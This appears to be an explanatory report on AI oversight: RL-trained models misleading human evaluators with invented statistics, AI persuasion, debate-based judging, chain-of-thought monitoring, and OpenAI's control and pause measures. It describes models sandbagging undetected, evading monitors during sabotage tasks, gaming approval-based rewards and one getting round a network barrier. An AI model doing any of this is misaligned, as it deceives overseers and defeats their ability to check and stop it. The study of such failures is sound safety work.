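After training, the models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests written by the programmer evaluating them, even though training had not used those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so the programmers depended more on their tests. The programmers remained careful, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

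When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from optimising a reward that shared people's weaknesses, not from reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's prover-verifier game supports this conclusion, since training a prover against a small verifier made its solutions easier for people to judge.

Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did not do much better than guessing on errors that had arisen unintentionally in Wen and colleagues' own model. A defence that catches every deliberately planted error may therefore still miss unintentional ones.

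The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits were tight. With an hour per program, the students might have caught many more errors, but an audit of 300 checks would then take 300 hours instead of 20.

### Does persuasive skill mislead a judge?

A generator that can change people's minds might also talk an auditor into a wrong verdict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how persuasive current models are. People discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and the study measured how far their opinions moved.

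The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but restricting the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, eliminated it.

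The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

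These experiments did not measure how well people judge. Policy opinions cannot be scored against a correct answer, nobody asked the participants to look for errors, and they heard only one side. An auditor, by contrast, has a definite question to answer and time to look things up. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this helps an audit little, because a wrong verdict enters the training data long before the auditor reconsiders it.

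The finding about false claims transfers best, because an auditor who relies on a generator's explanation instead of checking the output is in much the same position as the participants. Limiting the length of explanations might help, since it removed the AI's advantage in this study, but a short explanation can also leave out the step an auditor needs to check.

### Can AI help people judge?

One way to help auditors is to have a model point out possible faults, which people then verify. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied such critiques. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but that most studies of AI assistance have not.

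Assistance in general has a mixed record. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The help can still benefit people, because a team can fall short of its stronger member and outperform its weaker one. But if the AI is the stronger member, adding a person has on average made the result worse, and an audit depends on the person catching what the AI misses.

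People have trouble checking a machine's answer partly because they adopt it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which an algorithm's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Auditors who see the evaluator's verdict before forming their own may likewise agree with it too readily, and their agreement then looks like evidence that the evaluator is right. Recording their own verdict first would avoid this.

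Debate gives people two opposing arguments instead of one answer to accept. Carro and colleagues summarise the earlier experiments. In the first of these, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they had not fully read. Debate did help when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. In that setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Without a hidden text, judges often did as well answering directly as they did with a debate.

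Carro and colleagues' own study, in which people's accuracy rose by about 16 points after a debate, had no hidden text. It recruited 507 people and also tested other arrangements, most of which brought no clear gain:

| Arrangement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, then a question on a related topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
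| Debate, then separate votes combined | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Discussion among people who had read the debate | 63.0% | 62.2% | No |
| Discussion with two language models after the debate | 54.3% | 57.1% | No |

Combining separate votes worked better than letting people talk, perhaps because discussion makes opinions less independent. Discussion can also mislead panels of identical AI judges. When only one judge had the right answer, it gave that answer up after discussion 25.8% of the time, whereas a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. On panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

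People were also right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements made after reading the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. An audit could therefore send uncertain cases to more auditors. But Carro and colleagues' debaters were following instructions and had never trained against these judges. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training increased the number of confident mistakes, so confidence could become misleading when a generator is trained to win people's approval.

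### Keeping a monitor out of the training signal

Developers can also preserve a source of evidence by not training on it. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor can check this text for signs that the model intends to cheat. If the monitor's verdict were part of the reward, the model could increase its reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the monitor would stop flagging it in both cases.

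If a monitor's output isn't used in the reward, training doesn't push the generator to evade it, so its alarms stay informative for longer. But the monitor can't correct the generator directly. When it detects cheating, people have to find the cause, such as a faulty software test, fix it and train again.

Developers still create some pressure when they choose which models to keep. Suppose a monitor catches nine out of ten bad training runs and never raises a false alarm, and the developer starts a new run after every alarm until one passes. If a fifth of all runs go bad, the run that passes has a 2.4% chance of being bad. If four fifths go bad, the chance is 29%. If the training method always produces the fault, a run will pass after ten attempts on average, and the resulting model will be bad. Repeating the run is therefore much less safe than removing the cause of the fault.

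OpenAI has adopted a version of this separation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

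The rule is easy to break by accident. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community site, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some training runs had broken its own policy by including the models' reasoning in the reward. Affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that they had become harder to monitor, and it asked three outside organisations to review its analysis.

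### A model whose reasoning reveals less

A monitor can lose information even if nobody trains against it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The accompanying system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

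*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested Astra both under ordinary conditions and while pushing it to evade the monitors. When pushed to evade them, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

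Astra also has more control over what it writes while reasoning. Researchers measure this by giving a model instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. Forkast reports that the success rate rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Six months earlier, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* had reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on long passages of reasoning, a result OpenAI considered encouraging. The test conditions may differ, so the three figures may not form a trend. But a low rate in one generation of models evidently didn't guarantee a low rate in the next.

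The cause of the change is unclear. Forkast links it to Astra's architecture, which repeats some of its internal computation without producing any text. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

A drop in flagged misbehaviour is harder to interpret when the model is also harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol had misbehaved in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor had caught 90% of those cases, producing 18 flags. Nine flags for Astra could then mean that it misbehaved half as often, or that it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 45% of cases. Other alignment tests also favoured Astra, and monitors read a model's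 actions as well as its reasoning, so OpenAI's conclusion that Astra behaves better may well be right. But confirming it from the number of flags would require a separate estimate of how many cases the monitor misses. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their chain of thought.

### Who can stop a run

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the layered monitoring OpenAI had in place by August 2026. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the actions and the available reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to human teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the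 compute used by the activity it monitors.

This rule settles doubtful cases in favour of stopping. The default-judgment experiment had the opposite default. If a reviewer ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. In an audit with that default, a generator could get approval just by making its outputs slow to check.

In a layered system, automated evaluators determine what people see. The human teams can use the alerts they receive to estimate how often the system raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses something. To estimate misses, they need a sample that includes activity without alerts, and the arithmetic of clean audits applies in full to that sample.

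People have also caught failures while using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

Under the September guidelines, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including its use as a grader, so that they can undo the effects. This matters for co-training because a faulty evaluator affects every generator that learned from its scores.

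After a model in training got around a network barrier on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The company has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people still have to decide to give that order.

Outside organisations are beginning to check AI oversight systems. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which will put a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert oversight. OpenAI may ask the assessors to leave confidential details out of the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes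 the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limiting how capable future models can be based on how well people can monitor them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding an agreed level of capability, and that monitorability would be the main criterion at the first threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot yet verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.
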